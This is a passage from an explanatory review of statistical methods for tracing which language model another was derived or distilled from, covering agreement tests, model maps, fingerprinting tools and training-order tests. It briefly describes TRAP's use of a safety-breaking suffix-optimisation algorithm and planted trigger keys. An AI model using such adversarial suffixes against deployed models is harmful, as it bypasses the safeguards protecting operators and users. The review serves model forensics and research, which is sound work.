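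This formula assumes that the two rates come from separate samples, but here both come from the same prompts. Nikolić and colleagues compute z from only the two rates and the number of prompts, and they do not discuss this problem. A paired test would use only the prompts where either the base or the control matches the suspect, but not both. If the base alone matches on n₁ prompts and the control alone on n₂, then z = (n₁ − n₂)/√(n₁ + n₂). Suppose both match the suspect on 500 of the 1,000 prompts in the example. The base alone then matches on 120 and the control alone on 50, which gives a z of 5.4 instead of 3.2. This kind of overlap in matches is likely because some prompts are easier than others for every model. Ignoring the overlap probably makes the test miss some relationships rather than produce false positives.

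A more serious limitation is that the z-test measures only whether the base's lead would persist on new prompts. This is why it can give a p-value of 0.0007 with three controls, while the ranking method from the first section could never give one below 0.25 with the same three. The lead could be real and still have a cause other than descent.

### Results with different numbers of prompts and controls

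Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on two collections of Hugging Face models, over 600 in all. Bench-A has ten base models of 1 to 4 billion parameters and ten fine-tuned versions of each. Bench-B has smaller models, starting at 30 million parameters. It includes 57 base models, 383 derived models and 148 with no known relatives in the collection. Where uploaders had not declared a parent, the labels in Bench-B rely on names, descriptions or similar weights, so some may be wrong.

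In the main experiments, the examiner has no particular base in mind. The test finds the model that agrees most with the suspect and names it as the parent if its lead over all the others is significant. The table shows precision, the share of named parents that are correct, and recall, the share of derived models whose parent the test finds.

| Prompts | Bench-A precision | Bench-A recall | Bench-B precision | Bench-B recall |
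|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90 to 95% and recall 80 to 90%. More prompts make smaller leads statistically significant, which raises recall but lowers precision. Some model always agrees most with the suspect, and with enough prompts even a slight lead will pass the test, whatever its cause.

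When the examiner instead asked about one named base, precision was close to 100%. But the experiment used one random wrong base for each derived model, so the test would make a false accusation only if it happened to pick that same base. A real accuser is likely to name a base that already resembles the suspect, so precision could be lower in practice.

With four random controls instead of the full set, precision fell to 55% on Bench-A and below 10% on Bench-B. Nikolić and colleagues attribute the poor result on Bench-B to its variety, since four random models are unlikely to include, for example, a suitable control for a coding model. Precision may also have fallen simply because the true parent was often missing from the reduced set, in which case the test would have selected the next most similar model. Four random base models would include the true parent 40% of the time in Bench-A and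 7% of the time in Bench-B, which is not far from the precision in each case.

A tester can also choose prompts that the known models answer differently. Nikolić and colleagues drew 64 prompts at a time and kept the one on which the base and control models disagreed most. About 500 of these prompts worked as well as 3,000 random ones. But the selected prompts are no longer independent, so the p-values lose their theoretical guarantee.

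### Two assumptions behind the test

The test assumes that a derived model resembles its parent more than it resembles other models. With 3,000 prompts, the true parent had the highest agreement rate for 93% of the derived models in Bench-A and 89% in Bench-B. For most of the rest, more prompts would not help, because they do agree more with another model than with their parent. This can happen after heavy further training. The test can also wrongly link independent models that give similar answers, for instance because they share training data or a specialised purpose such as medical diagnosis.

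Two models can agree often even when neither was derived from the other. GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 Medium, two sizes of the same design that OpenAI trained separately, gave the same token 64% of the time on 1,000 random prompts. The average for pairs of base models in Bench-B was 33%. The suspect in the worked example agreed with its supposed parent 62% of the time, slightly less often than the two GPT-2 models agreed with each other.

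The other assumption is that the controls show how much agreement to expect without descent. This fails if, for example, only general models serve as controls for two coding models, whose shared specialty could then look like descent. A control related to the base can instead hide real descent. Someone testing whether Composer 2 came from Kimi K2.5 should not use Composer 2's sibling, Composer 2.5, as a control, because the siblings might well agree with each other more than Composer 2 agrees with Kimi, and the test would then find no evidence of descent.

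Statistical theory doesn't determine how often either assumption fails, so the error rates apply only to models like those in the benchmarks. Kimi K2.5 has more than 250 times as many parameters as the largest benchmark model. Nikolić and colleagues also leave out copyists who know about the test and alter their model's answers to evade it.

Two later methods change what the examiner asks. *Stemma* (2026) is designed for cases like Composer 2, in which the examiner can run the base but can only get text replies from the suspect. It constructs the fingerprint using the base's logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities. It too assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect to detect the test prompts or change its replies to them. *READER* (2026) does not use a fixed list of prompts. A trained classifier identifies evidence of the source model in each reply, and the examiner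 can combine this evidence across as many varied queries as are available.

### Returning a set of relatives

A model can have several ancestors among the candidates, such as a parent and a grandparent, but the tester above returns at most one. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Model Provenance Set, a method that can return several models or none. It uses a distance between each candidate and the suspect, which can be as simple as the share of prompts on which the two give different tokens.

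The null hypothesis is that all candidates are equally distant from the suspect. To test it, the examiner shuffles the candidates' results separately for each prompt, recomputes the distances and repeats this many times. If the closest candidate stands out more than the closest one does in 95% of the shuffles, the examiner moves it into the set of relatives and tests the remaining candidates. The procedure stops when no remaining candidate stands out. Shuffling within each prompt preserves the pairing of results by prompt, which the z-test does not account for.

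For example, suppose five candidates disagree with the suspect on 40%, 48%, 65%, 66% and 67% of 1,000 prompts. The procedure first adds the model at 40% to the set of relatives because its rate is clearly lower than the others. It then adds the model at 48%, whose rate is clearly lower than those of the remaining three. The last three are too close together to distinguish, so the procedure stops with two relatives.

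Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 455 models from Hugging Face with up to about 3 billion parameters, using 100,000 prompts by default. When 50 candidates included a parent and a grandparent, the set the method returned contained both in 96% of cases and averaged 2.1 models. They also compared the meaning of the replies instead of the tokens. Both measures work well for parents, but similarity in meaning detects grandparents better, because repeated fine-tuning changes the exact tokens more than the meaning.

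They also prove that, with enough prompts, the set contains all true relatives with at least 95% probability. The proof defines true relatives as the candidates with the smallest expected distance from the suspect. Under this definition, an unrelated model counts if it is the closest candidate, and a grandparent doesn't count if it is more distant than the parent. The theorem therefore doesn't ensure that the method finds ancestors, and the evidence that it does is the 96% figure from the experiments.

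The method also treats unrelated models as equally distant from the suspect, which is probably not exactly true. In the example, if the candidates at 65%, 66% and 67% kept those rates over 100,000 prompts, the differences would be significant and the procedure would add an unrelated model to the set. This did not happen in the experiments, and the reason is unclear. When the candidates included no ancestors, the average p-value was above 0.85. In theory, the average should be about 0.5 if the null hypothesis is true, and lower if the distances are unequal. The software may therefore differ from the published description. This does not undermine the measured results, but it is a reason not to rely on the stated confidence level.

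### Maps of many models

Instead of judging one suspect, an examiner can measure the distances between all pairs of models and arrange them in a tree. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, borrow a method from population genetics. They treat a prompt as a gene and the possible next tokens as its variants, so each model resembles a population in which some variants are more common than others. If P₁(t|c) is the share of replies in which model 1 continues prompt c with token t, the similarity of two models is

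S = ΣP₁(t|c)P₂(t|c) / √(ΣP₁(t|c)² × ΣP₂(t|c)²),

where each sum covers all prompts and tokens. The distance is −ln S.

Suppose one model continues a single prompt with "red" in 75% of replies and "blue" in 25%, while another uses each word half the time. The numerator is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.5, the denominator is √(0.625 × 0.5) = 0.559, and S is 0.89. Unlike the provenance tester, this measure includes a model's less likely answers, but estimating their probabilities requires repeated sampling. Yax and colleagues chose 128 prompts with 32 replies each, or 4,096 short queries per model. With too few replies per prompt, all models look very different. When models divide text into tokens differently, the method compares the first four characters of each reply.

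A standard algorithm from genetics then builds a tree from the distances. Using prompts from mathematical texts, it correctly reconstructed the relationships among five fine-tuned descendants of Mistral 7B. Using prompts from computer code, it got the branches right but misplaced the root. The algorithm assumes that common ancestors are extinct, as they usually are in biology, so it puts every model at the tip of a branch. A base model such as Mistral 7B therefore appears beside its descendants rather than above them.

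Yax and colleagues mapped 111 open and 45 closed models, and most fell into their known families. OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models were close together although their developers trained them separately, which Yax and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data. Two models can therefore be close on the map without either being derived from the other.

Chat services are also harder to test because they add hidden text around the user's message, so the model is no longer continuing the examiner's sentence. This text differs between services. Yax and colleagues mapped such models separately for this reason. The provenance tester should have the same difficulty, since it too compares the first token of a reply.

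*LLM DNA*, a paper submitted to the 2026 ICLR conference, compares models using their whole replies. Each model answers 600 questions, 100 from each of six public datasets. A separate embedding model converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the examiner joins the 600 lists into one long list. The examiner then multiplies this list by a fixed table of random numbers to reduce it to 128 numbers, the model's "DNA". The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma shows that random projections of this kind approximately preserve the distances between models. The examiner can add a new model without recomputing the DNA of the others.

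The experiments covered 305 models. A classifier trained on some pairs of models had to identify which of the other pairs were related according to Hugging Face. Its AUC was between 0.98 and 0.99, depending on the embedding model, compared with 0.79 for a classifier using PhyloLM's distances. However, only a fifth of the 166 pairs (83 related and 83 random) were available for testing, and most random pairs are easy to reject. When the test included only models that use Qwen2's tokenizer, which tend to be more alike, the AUC fell to between 0.93 and 0.96, while PhyloLM's was 0.76.

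*LLM DNA* attributes many of the false positives to gaps in Hugging Face's records, but several of the listed examples look like real errors. One pairs Falcon-7B-Instruct with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which come from different developers and have no known common ancestor. Others pair different generations of Qwen, which need not share any weights. The paper also takes the closeness of Orca 2 and Vicuna v1.1 as a sign of shared lineage, but Orca 2 is a fine-tune of Llama 2, and the order test found Vicuna v1.1 unrelated to Llama 2. The map is useful for deciding which pairs to investigate, but closeness on it does not establish descent.

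### Recognising one particular model

Sometimes the examiner wants to identify the existing model an application uses rather than trace a model's descent. Asking the model directly is unreliable. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) found that SOLAR-10.7B identified itself as GPT-3 and a small Phi-3 model identified itself as GPT-4. This often happens when developers train a model on text that another company's model produced. An operator can also hide a model's identity by giving it a false name in the system prompt, the instructions an application adds before the user's message.

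Even wrong answers can be distinctive, however, and LLMmap uses them to identify models. It sends eight questions, chosen from about 50 candidates because they work well together. The candidates included "Who created you?", requests that a model ought to refuse, questions about ethics, and sentences that mix several languages. A good question draws different replies from different models but similar replies from the same model under different system prompts and settings. A small neural network then compares the replies with those it was trained on, which came from simulated applications with 60 different system prompts. LLMmap correctly identified which of 42 known models it was questioning more than 95% of the time.

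This version always returns one of the 42 models, even if the real model is not among them. Pasquini and colleagues also built an open version, which converts the replies into a signature and finds the closest match in a database. Users can add signatures for new models without retraining the network. Neither version tests for descent, because the network learns to separate even closely related models, such as two versions of Phi-3 that differ in how much text they can accept at once.

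Someone who has a model's weights can instead construct a prompt that only that model answers in a particular way. *TRAP* (Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues, 2024) starts with a request for a random string of, say, four digits. The examiner picks a target answer, such as 4713, and adds a suffix of 20 or so arbitrary tokens to the request. An algorithm developed to break models' safety training then uses the weights to find token replacements that make the target more likely, and repeats this for 1,500 steps. The finished suffix looks like gibberish, but the chosen model usually responds to it with the target. Another model would do so by chance only once in 10,000 tries.

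The suffix must not reveal the answer. One early suffix contained the fragments "forty seven" and "XIII", and a different model answered 4713. Gubri and colleagues therefore exclude digits and hundreds of words associated with numbers. With four-digit targets, Llama-2-7B-chat gave the target in 95.2% of its valid answers, Vicuna-7B in 97.0% and Guanaco-7B in 100%. Other models gave it at most 0.2% of the time. The method worked less well with some system prompts, and an operator could block it by filtering out prompts that look like gibberish.

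Gubri and colleagues tested suffixes under different sampling settings and system prompts, but not after the target model was fine-tuned further. Their results suggest that a suffix might stop working in that case. Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B are both fine-tuned versions of the first Llama 7B, yet suffixes made for one almost never worked on the other. TRAP can therefore give strong evidence that an application uses a particular model, but a negative result does not rule out a descendant of that model.

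Some developers instead plant a secret key before release by training the model to give a prearranged reply to a trigger that only they know. An examiner can use LLMmap and TRAP even on models without a planted key.

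## Telling inherited weights from shared training data

Question-based tests are least reliable when two models have learned from the same text, because separately trained models can then answer more alike than a model and one derived from it. Pythia, a family of research models from EleutherAI, is an example. It comes in two versions, one trained on a public text collection called the Pile and the other on a deduplicated copy of it. Neither version inherited trained weights from the other.

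*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures how often the two versions of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia give the same token when prompted with passages from the Pile. Nikolić and colleagues' tester uses this same measure, the agreement rate. The two versions agreed 79.8% of the time. Two models fine-tuned from the first version agreed with it 82.1% and 77.1% of the time, and ten unrelated controls agreed with it between 49% and 65% of the time. With these controls, the tester would wrongly report that one version descends from the other, with a p-value of about 1 in 100,000.

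Adding the deduplicated version to the controls would prevent false accusations of this kind, but the test would then miss the real fine-tune at 77.1%.

Such errors may be rare overall. When *Witness Overlap* (2026) reran the tester on 176 models, the tester wrongly linked one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. But the rate depends on how many pairs share training data, and a developer who used the same public corpus as the accuser faces a higher risk of a false link.

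The same difficulty arises with image generators. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) identified 35 training images that Stable Diffusion 1.5 had memorised, and version 1.4 had memorised 32 of them too. Version 1.5 continues the training of version 1.4 on the same data, so the overlap could come from either the inherited weights or the shared data.

*Stemma* assumes that shared mistakes are better evidence than shared correct answers, so it keeps only questions that the base model answers wrongly and that unrelated models seldom answer the same way. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answers, especially if they come from one company or are highly accurate. The selection therefore helps only if some of the unrelated models have training data like the base model's.

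### TokenPrint's scale of similarity

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, a paper from August 2026, measured how much resemblance shared data produces compared with other relationships. They wrote 250 unfinished prompts and fixed the list before comparing any models. The prompts include "The capital of Burkina Faso is", fragments of code, and sentences in Chinese and nine other languages. For each prompt, the examiner lists a model's 20 most probable next tokens. The similarity of two lists A and B is their Jaccard overlap,

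J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The score for two models is the average over all prompts.

Some tokens, such as "the", rank high after almost any prompt, and models with the same tokenizer share more of them. To correct for this, Wu and colleagues also compare one model's list for a prompt with the other model's list for a different prompt. They do this for 200 random mismatched pairs of prompts and subtract the average from the raw score.

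For example, suppose that after "The capital of France is" one model's top four tokens are "Paris", "the", "a" and "located", and another's are "Paris", "the", "a" and "known". The lists share three of their five distinct tokens, so the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6. After "The capital of Burkina Faso is", the second model's top four are "Ouagadougou", "the", "a" and "called". This list shares only "the" and "a" with the first model's list for France, so the overlap is 2/6, or 0.33. The corrected score is 0.6 − 0.33 = 0.27.

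The table shows the average scores among 32 open-weight models.

| Relationship | Pairs | Raw score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical training data, no shared weights | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Two sizes from one family | 36 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| No known relationship | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

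A raw score of 0.48 means two models typically share about 13 of their 20 tokens, while 0.22 means about 7. Models trained on identical data are clearly more alike than unrelated models, but it is much less certain that they are more alike than parent and child models, because each of the top two categories contains only three pairs.

The three pairs with identical data are all Pythia models of different sizes. The three fine-tuned models are all R1 distillations, which DeepSeek made by training Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. They score from 0.29 to 0.57 against their base models. More ordinary fine-tunes resemble their base models much more closely. Qwen2.5-32B and its chat version score 0.81, the highest of any pair, but judging by the pair counts, Wu and colleagues classed them as "two sizes from one family". Shared data therefore seems to produce more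 resemblance than inherited weights do only when the descendant has had unusually heavy further training.

### The Pile-trained models and the R1 distillations

The Pythia models share a tokenizer and a training recipe as well as their data, so the tokenizer or the recipe could explain their resemblance. Wu and colleagues therefore compared Pythia with other models trained on the Pile, using the final output instead of the internal layer used for the table above. The Pythia models had an average corrected score of 0.43 with each other. They had the same average with GPT-NeoX-20B, a separate EleutherAI project, and with RWKV-4, which has a recurrent design instead of the usual transformer. They scored 0.35 with models from the chip company Cerebras, which used its own recipe and a different tokenizer. Some of this drop may come from the tokenizer, because different tokenizers can split the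 same word differently. Unrelated pairs scored 0.15.

The resemblance also appears before the models have learned many facts. After 0.7% of their training, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B already had a corrected score of 0.25, though the right answer was among a model's top 20 tokens for only 2% of the factual prompts. Having both learned the correct answers therefore can't be the main reason they resembled each other.

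An examiner who uses TokenPrint to find a model's parent will often find a close relative instead. Wu and colleagues ranked 33 candidates by similarity to each of five R1 distillations. The true base came first once and second four times.

| R1 distillation | Most similar candidate | Score | True base | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.27 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.26 |
| Qwen 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.31 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.31 |
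| Qwen 14B | R1 distillation of Qwen2.5-32B | 0.47 | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.46 |
| Qwen 32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.58 | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.57 |
| Llama 8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.32 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 |

When Wu and colleagues removed the true base from the list, a related model from the same developer still came first every time. A high rank therefore doesn't show that the real parent is among the candidates. The scores also don't separate parent models from unrelated ones. GPT-2 XL and OPT-6.7B, which OpenAI and Meta trained separately on overlapping web text, score 0.40, while the Llama distillation and its base score only 0.29.

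Wu and colleagues also state the difficulty as a theorem. If inheriting weights and training on the same data can lead to the same recorded responses, no score computed from those responses can distinguish the two. This is true, but it applies only if the examiner records responses that both histories could equally well produce. It therefore doesn't support their broader conclusion that no behavioural evidence can ever identify the mechanism.

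An examiner who has the weights can avoid the problem by using tests such as the order test, which respond to the starting weights, not the data. Thakur and Khoury likewise report that their weight-based score separated fine-tuned, pruned and quantized descendants from both independently trained and distilled models. Some internal measurements also rank derived pairs above pairs that share only training data. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello, 2026) measured how much attention each token in a document receives from the whole model. On this measure, base models and their chat versions had an average correlation of 0.968, compared with 0.821 for models trained on the same data from different seeds.

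Without access to the weights, the examiner needs a question whose answer depends on some random feature of one training run, such as the order in which the model saw its training examples.

### How training order leaves a trace

Developers normally shuffle their training data. A model predicts a passage best shortly after training on it, then gradually gets worse at predicting it, so at the end of training it tends to predict recent examples slightly better than early ones. Kuditipudi and colleagues compare this to a palimpsest, a parchment on which traces of older writing remain beneath the new.

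*The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026), an essay by one of the paper's co-authors, shows the effect using the loss, which is the average negative log-probability of a text's tokens. The loss of OLMo 2 7B on a passage fell from 2.74 to 2.48 within about 25 training steps of a single exposure, then rose but stayed between 2.50 and 2.55 for the rest of the 200 steps shown. In another experiment, a checkpoint from step 80,000 had the lowest loss on examples from step 75,000 and progressively higher loss on those from steps 50,000, 25,000 and 5,000. Its loss was highest on examples from step 100,000, which it had not yet seen. A model trained on the data in a different order showed no such pattern.

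The original Pythia researchers found that memorised passages were spread evenly over training. Potts suspects they missed the effect because they counted only passages the model could recite word for word. According to *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on how models change during training, later work with better methods has confirmed that order matters. *Fresh in memory* (2025) found a related trace in a model fine-tuned on six datasets in succession. The average activations for the datasets lined up along one direction in the order the model was trained on them, and the pattern remained after 30 more training passes over all the data mixed together.

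Kuditipudi and colleagues turn the effect into a test of descent. They take a random sample of the base model's training examples, xᵢ, and record the step tᵢ at which the base saw each one. They then compute

ρ(log μ(xᵢ), tᵢ),

where μ(xᵢ) is the probability that the suspect gives to example i and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. If the suspect descends from the base, it should give slightly higher probabilities to the examples that the base saw later, so the correlation should be positive.

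Suppose another developer trained a model on exactly the same texts but shuffled them separately. That model may give all of the texts high probabilities, but it won't give higher ones to texts that came late in the base's training, except by chance. If the suspect is independent of the base's shuffle, all orders are equally likely, so the argument behind the permutation test applies, with training examples in place of hidden units. The p-value is therefore exact whatever the data were and however the suspect's maker trained it. Kuditipudi and colleagues use Student's t-distribution instead of reshuffling the examples, and this is a very good approximation for samples this large.

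The samples have to be large because the correlation is usually only between 0.001 and 0.1. A correlation of 0.02 gives a p-value of 0.26 with 1,000 examples, but about 1 in 8 billion with 100,000.

### Subtracting a reference model

Most of the variation in the probabilities has nothing to do with memory. A software licence is easier to predict than a poem, whenever the model saw it. Kuditipudi and colleagues therefore subtract the log-probability that an independent reference model μ₀ gives to the same example, and compute

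ρ(log μ(xᵢ) − log μ₀(xᵢ), tᵢ).

The table shows an invented example with four texts.

| Training step | Suspect's log-probability | Reference's log-probability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.9 | −3.0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | −1.0 | −1.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | −3.4 | −3.7 | 0.3 |
| 4 | −1.8 | −2.2 | 0.4 |

The suspect's own log-probabilities have a rank correlation of 0 with the training steps, while the differences have a correlation of 1.

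A good reference model assigns high and low likelihoods to the same texts as the suspect does, but was not trained on them in the same order as the base. For the deduplicated Pythia-6.9B, a test on 20 million tokens gave a p-value of 0.21 with no reference, 0.008 with Llama 3 8B, and 8 × 10⁻²⁰ with the non-deduplicated Pythia-6.9B. The most useful reference here is therefore a separately trained model with nearly the same data, even though such a model misleads a tester who compares agreement rates.

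### Results on Pythia and OLMo

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 derived models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, 29 from Pythia and 12 from OLMo. Their makers used supervised fine-tuning, training on human preferences, and averaging of several fine-tuned models. The paper reports p-values of about 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸) or less in all but six cases, though its detailed results contain seven higher values. Four of the seven are below 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is still strong evidence. The test clearly missed only three models, with p-values of 0.03, 0.33 and 0.64.

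All three are small Pythia models with 1.4 billion parameters. Their loss on the pretraining data rose from about 3 to between 4.5 and 5.6, so the typical probability they gave to the correct next token fell from 5% to about 1% or less. Kuditipudi and colleagues conclude that the models' makers avoided detection only by badly damaging the models. But one of the three appears from its name to be a finance model, and a specialised model can be useful even if it predicts general web text poorly.

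The test also distinguishes the two versions of Pythia-1.4B, the pair that misled the agreement-rate tester. Each version had a p-value of about 10⁻²³ or 10⁻²² against its own training order, while the p-values against the other version's order were 0.15 and 0.96. Six other models trained in neither order, including three generations of OLMo and Llama 3 8B, all had p-values above 0.1.

The model released as the deduplicated Pythia-2.8B, which researchers had often used to study training, appears to be mislabelled. It showed no trace of the deduplicated order (p = 0.91) but matched the order of the original data (p = 10⁻⁶⁰). Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also found Pythia variants that did not match their labels. They looked at early checkpoints, where training has not yet affected some rare tokens. The order of the data determines which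 tokens these are, so two models that share an order should have the same unaffected tokens.

The trace can survive long further training. Kuditipudi and colleagues compared a base checkpoint of Pythia-6.9B from halfway through its training with a suspect checkpoint that had twice as much training, and got a p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁶⁶. OLMo still matched the order of its first pass through the data after 544 billion more tokens, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. A later OLMo still matched after 2.3 trillion more tokens, with a p-value below 10⁻⁴, but the test took 256 million tokens of queries. Continued pretraining like Composer 2's would therefore not necessarily hide a model's origin.

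### What a match in training order means

Unlike the weight tests, this test can show which model was derived from the other. If the supposed base had started from the suspect's weights, its developer would have shuffled the training data after the suspect already existed, so the suspect could not contain any trace of that shuffle. With Miqu and Llama 2, only the release dates showed which came first. If Miqu matched the order of Llama 2's training data, that would be enough to rule out Llama 2 being derived from Miqu.

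However, models trained separately can share a training order, so a match does not always mean inherited weights. EleutherAI trained all sizes of Pythia on the same sequence of examples, and four sizes from 1.4 to 12 billion parameters all match it, though none started from another's weights. Models from two different teams could match for the same reason if the teams used the same public code, data and seed. The p-value is still correct, because the models do depend on the same shuffle. But before calling the suspect a derivative, the examiner has to rule out a separate training run that used the same order.

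### When the examiner has only text

Many services do not report the probability of a text the user supplies. The examiner can instead send the first 16 tokens of a training example and check whether the model's next token matches the example. One reply gives very little information about the probability, but the errors average out over many examples. Kuditipudi and colleagues detected OLMo-7B itself with a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, using 3 million examples from its training data and one reply per example. Four replies per example lowered the p-value to 5.6 × 10⁻⁷, but 16 gave 6.4 × 10⁻⁶, so more replies did not reliably help.

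Kuditipudi and colleagues propose two methods for a harder case, in which the examiner cannot query the model and has only text the model has already written, such as the posts of a social media account.

*Counting matches* works because models tend to repeat phrases from their training data, especially recent data. The examiner searches the base model's training batches for runs of up to eight tokens that also occur in the text, counts the matches in each batch, and correlates the counts with the order of the batches. For text from an unmodified Pythia-6.9B checkpoint, the median p-value was 0.30 with 640,000 tokens, 0.025 with 1.28 million and 0.0003 with 19.2 million. Given these figures, a realistic requirement is a million tokens or more, although the paper's abstract gives several hundred thousand. At 50 tokens per post, 1.28 million tokens is about 25,600 posts. Further training weakens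 the signal. With 19.2 million tokens, the median p-value rose to 0.044 after 10,000 more steps and to 0.29 after 43,000 more steps.

*Reshuffling* needs far less text but much more computing. The examiner goes back to a late checkpoint of the base and repeats the rest of its training several times, each time with the remaining data in a new random order. If the text came from the base, the base should give it a higher likelihood than these copies do. The score is

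z = (L₀ − m)/s,

where L₀ is the text's average log-likelihood under the base, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the same quantity across the copies. For example, if the base gives −2.100 and the copies average −2.110 with a standard deviation of 0.002, z is 5.

Most of the experiments used tiny models with about 3 million parameters, trained on TinyStories. Repeating the last 2% of training was enough to get p-values below 0.001 from 320 tokens of text. But the method lost its power if the suspect model was fine-tuned on as little as 1% of the amount of data used in the original training. Repeating more of the training made the method more robust.

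For a more realistic test, Kuditipudi and colleagues used three existing checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, each trained on a different shuffle of the same final 50 billion tokens. They generated text from one and used the other two as the copies. With 640 tokens, the median p-value was 0.0014, but the p-value was 0.06 or higher in a quarter of the trials.

Even the median overstates the evidence from a single text. Kuditipudi and colleagues treat z as normally distributed, which is a poor approximation when m and s are estimated from only two copies. A z of 3 gives a p-value of 0.0013 under the normal distribution, but about 0.12 after allowing for the uncertainty in m and s. The result is encouraging, but a serious accusation would need more copies, each requiring about 1% of the original pretraining compute.

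### The costs of the test

The test requires someone who has kept the training order and is willing to use it. The researchers could test Pythia and OLMo because both projects publish their data. Developers of other open-weight models may withhold theirs because of copyright claims or competition, though they can still run the test privately. Moonshot might have been able to test Composer 2 for Kimi's training order, but an outsider could not. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part of the order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

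An outsider who relies on a developer's records of training order also has to trust them. A dishonest accuser could first measure which training examples the suspect model assigns the highest probability, then claim that its own model was trained on those examples last. The p-value is valid only if the order was chosen independently of the suspect model. Developers could guard against this by publishing a cryptographic hash of the order when they release a model, so that any later change could be detected.

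Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that 8 million sequences of eight tokens are typically enough for a p-value below 0.001. The queries would cost $179 at the May 2025 prices of GPT-4.1 mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models. But the estimate assumes seven requests per sequence, or 56 million in total. Sending them would take six and a half days at 100 requests per second, and the provider might well notice or block them. The hidden text that chat services add would be another obstacle.

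Potts leaves open whether a copyist could hide the trace with little effort, and mentions recent methods for editing memorised text out of a model's weights as one possible way to do it. If the training order is public, a copyist might also try to cancel the trend by training the model again on its earliest examples.

The test is of little help in detecting a new model trained on the base's outputs instead of copied from its weights. Potts reports that in pilot experiments the researchers detected this only when the set of outputs was enormous, possibly as large as the base's own training data.

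## Detecting training on another model's outputs

Tests that compare weights show a distilled model as independent of its teacher, because the student learned only from the teacher's text. If the student started from a published base model, these tests link it to that base instead. For example, DeepSeek's R1 distillations would match the Qwen and Llama models they started from rather than R1.

A model introducing itself by another model's name is weak evidence of distillation, because an operator can set the name in the system prompt, and a model can learn it from web pages that quote the other model. Even if a model calls itself Claude because it was trained on replies from Anthropic's Claude, the name does not show how many replies its developer used or who collected them.

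### Comparing a model with its earlier version

In July 2026, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) published a test for distillation in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*. It requires a reference model, which is ideally a version of the suspect from before the suspected distillation. The examiner collects replies to the same questions from several candidate teachers and measures how probable each reply is under the suspect S and the reference R. If a candidate gives reply y to question x, its score is

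f = ℓ_R(x, y) − ℓ_S(x, y),

where ℓ is a model's loss on the reply. The candidate with the highest average score is the one the suspect has moved towards most.

Suppose candidate A writes simple, predictable text, with a loss of 0.60 under the reference and 0.55 under the suspect. Candidate B's text has a loss of 1.40 under the reference and 1.10 under the suspect. The suspect's loss is still lower on A's text than on B's, but it is 0.30 below the reference's loss on B's text and only 0.05 below it on A's, so the examiner picks B. Without the reference, the examiner would have picked A.

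Rawat and colleagues trained small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on replies to about 1,000 mathematics problems. The replies came from three teacher models, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers kept the 19 students that had improved at mathematics and added Gemma-3-27B, which had taught none of them, as a fourth candidate teacher. The method identified the right teacher for all 19, using problems that were not in the training data. The student's loss alone identified the right teacher for only two, fewer than guessing would. In one case, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher.

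Given ten candidates, the method also identified R1 as the source for six R1 distillations and for s1.1-32B, another model trained on R1's replies. It failed on all seven when the examiner had only R1's final answers and not the reasoning that preceded them. This is a serious limitation for closed models, which often hide their reasoning.

Naming the most likely teacher is easier than deciding whether there was one. To decide that, Rawat and colleagues require the best candidate to beat the runner-up by a minimum margin on two sets of questions. With margins set using other students, they detected 13 of the 19 distillations and made no false detections when they removed the true teacher from the candidates. But they detected only one of the seven students of Llama-3.3-70B, which does not produce long reasoning. When they set the margin without any students of the teacher being tested, as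 an examiner investigating a new teacher would have to, they made five false detections in 19 trials.

The choice of reference also matters. For students built on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and taught by GPT-OSS, accuracy fell from 100% to 0% when the reference was a Llama model without instruction training. Presumably the comparison then measured the effects of instruction training as well as distillation.

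Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to models whose history is disputed. Alibaba's QwQ-32B had moved most towards R1 since its preview version. The preview came out before R1 and the final model after it, so the final model could have been trained on R1's outputs. R1 itself appeared closest to OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview, but the reference model for that comparison was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, which is much older and smaller than R1. For GPT-OSS they had to use GPT-2 XL as the reference, which they consider unlikely to be reliable. They call these results preliminary. One of the paper's authors works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models.

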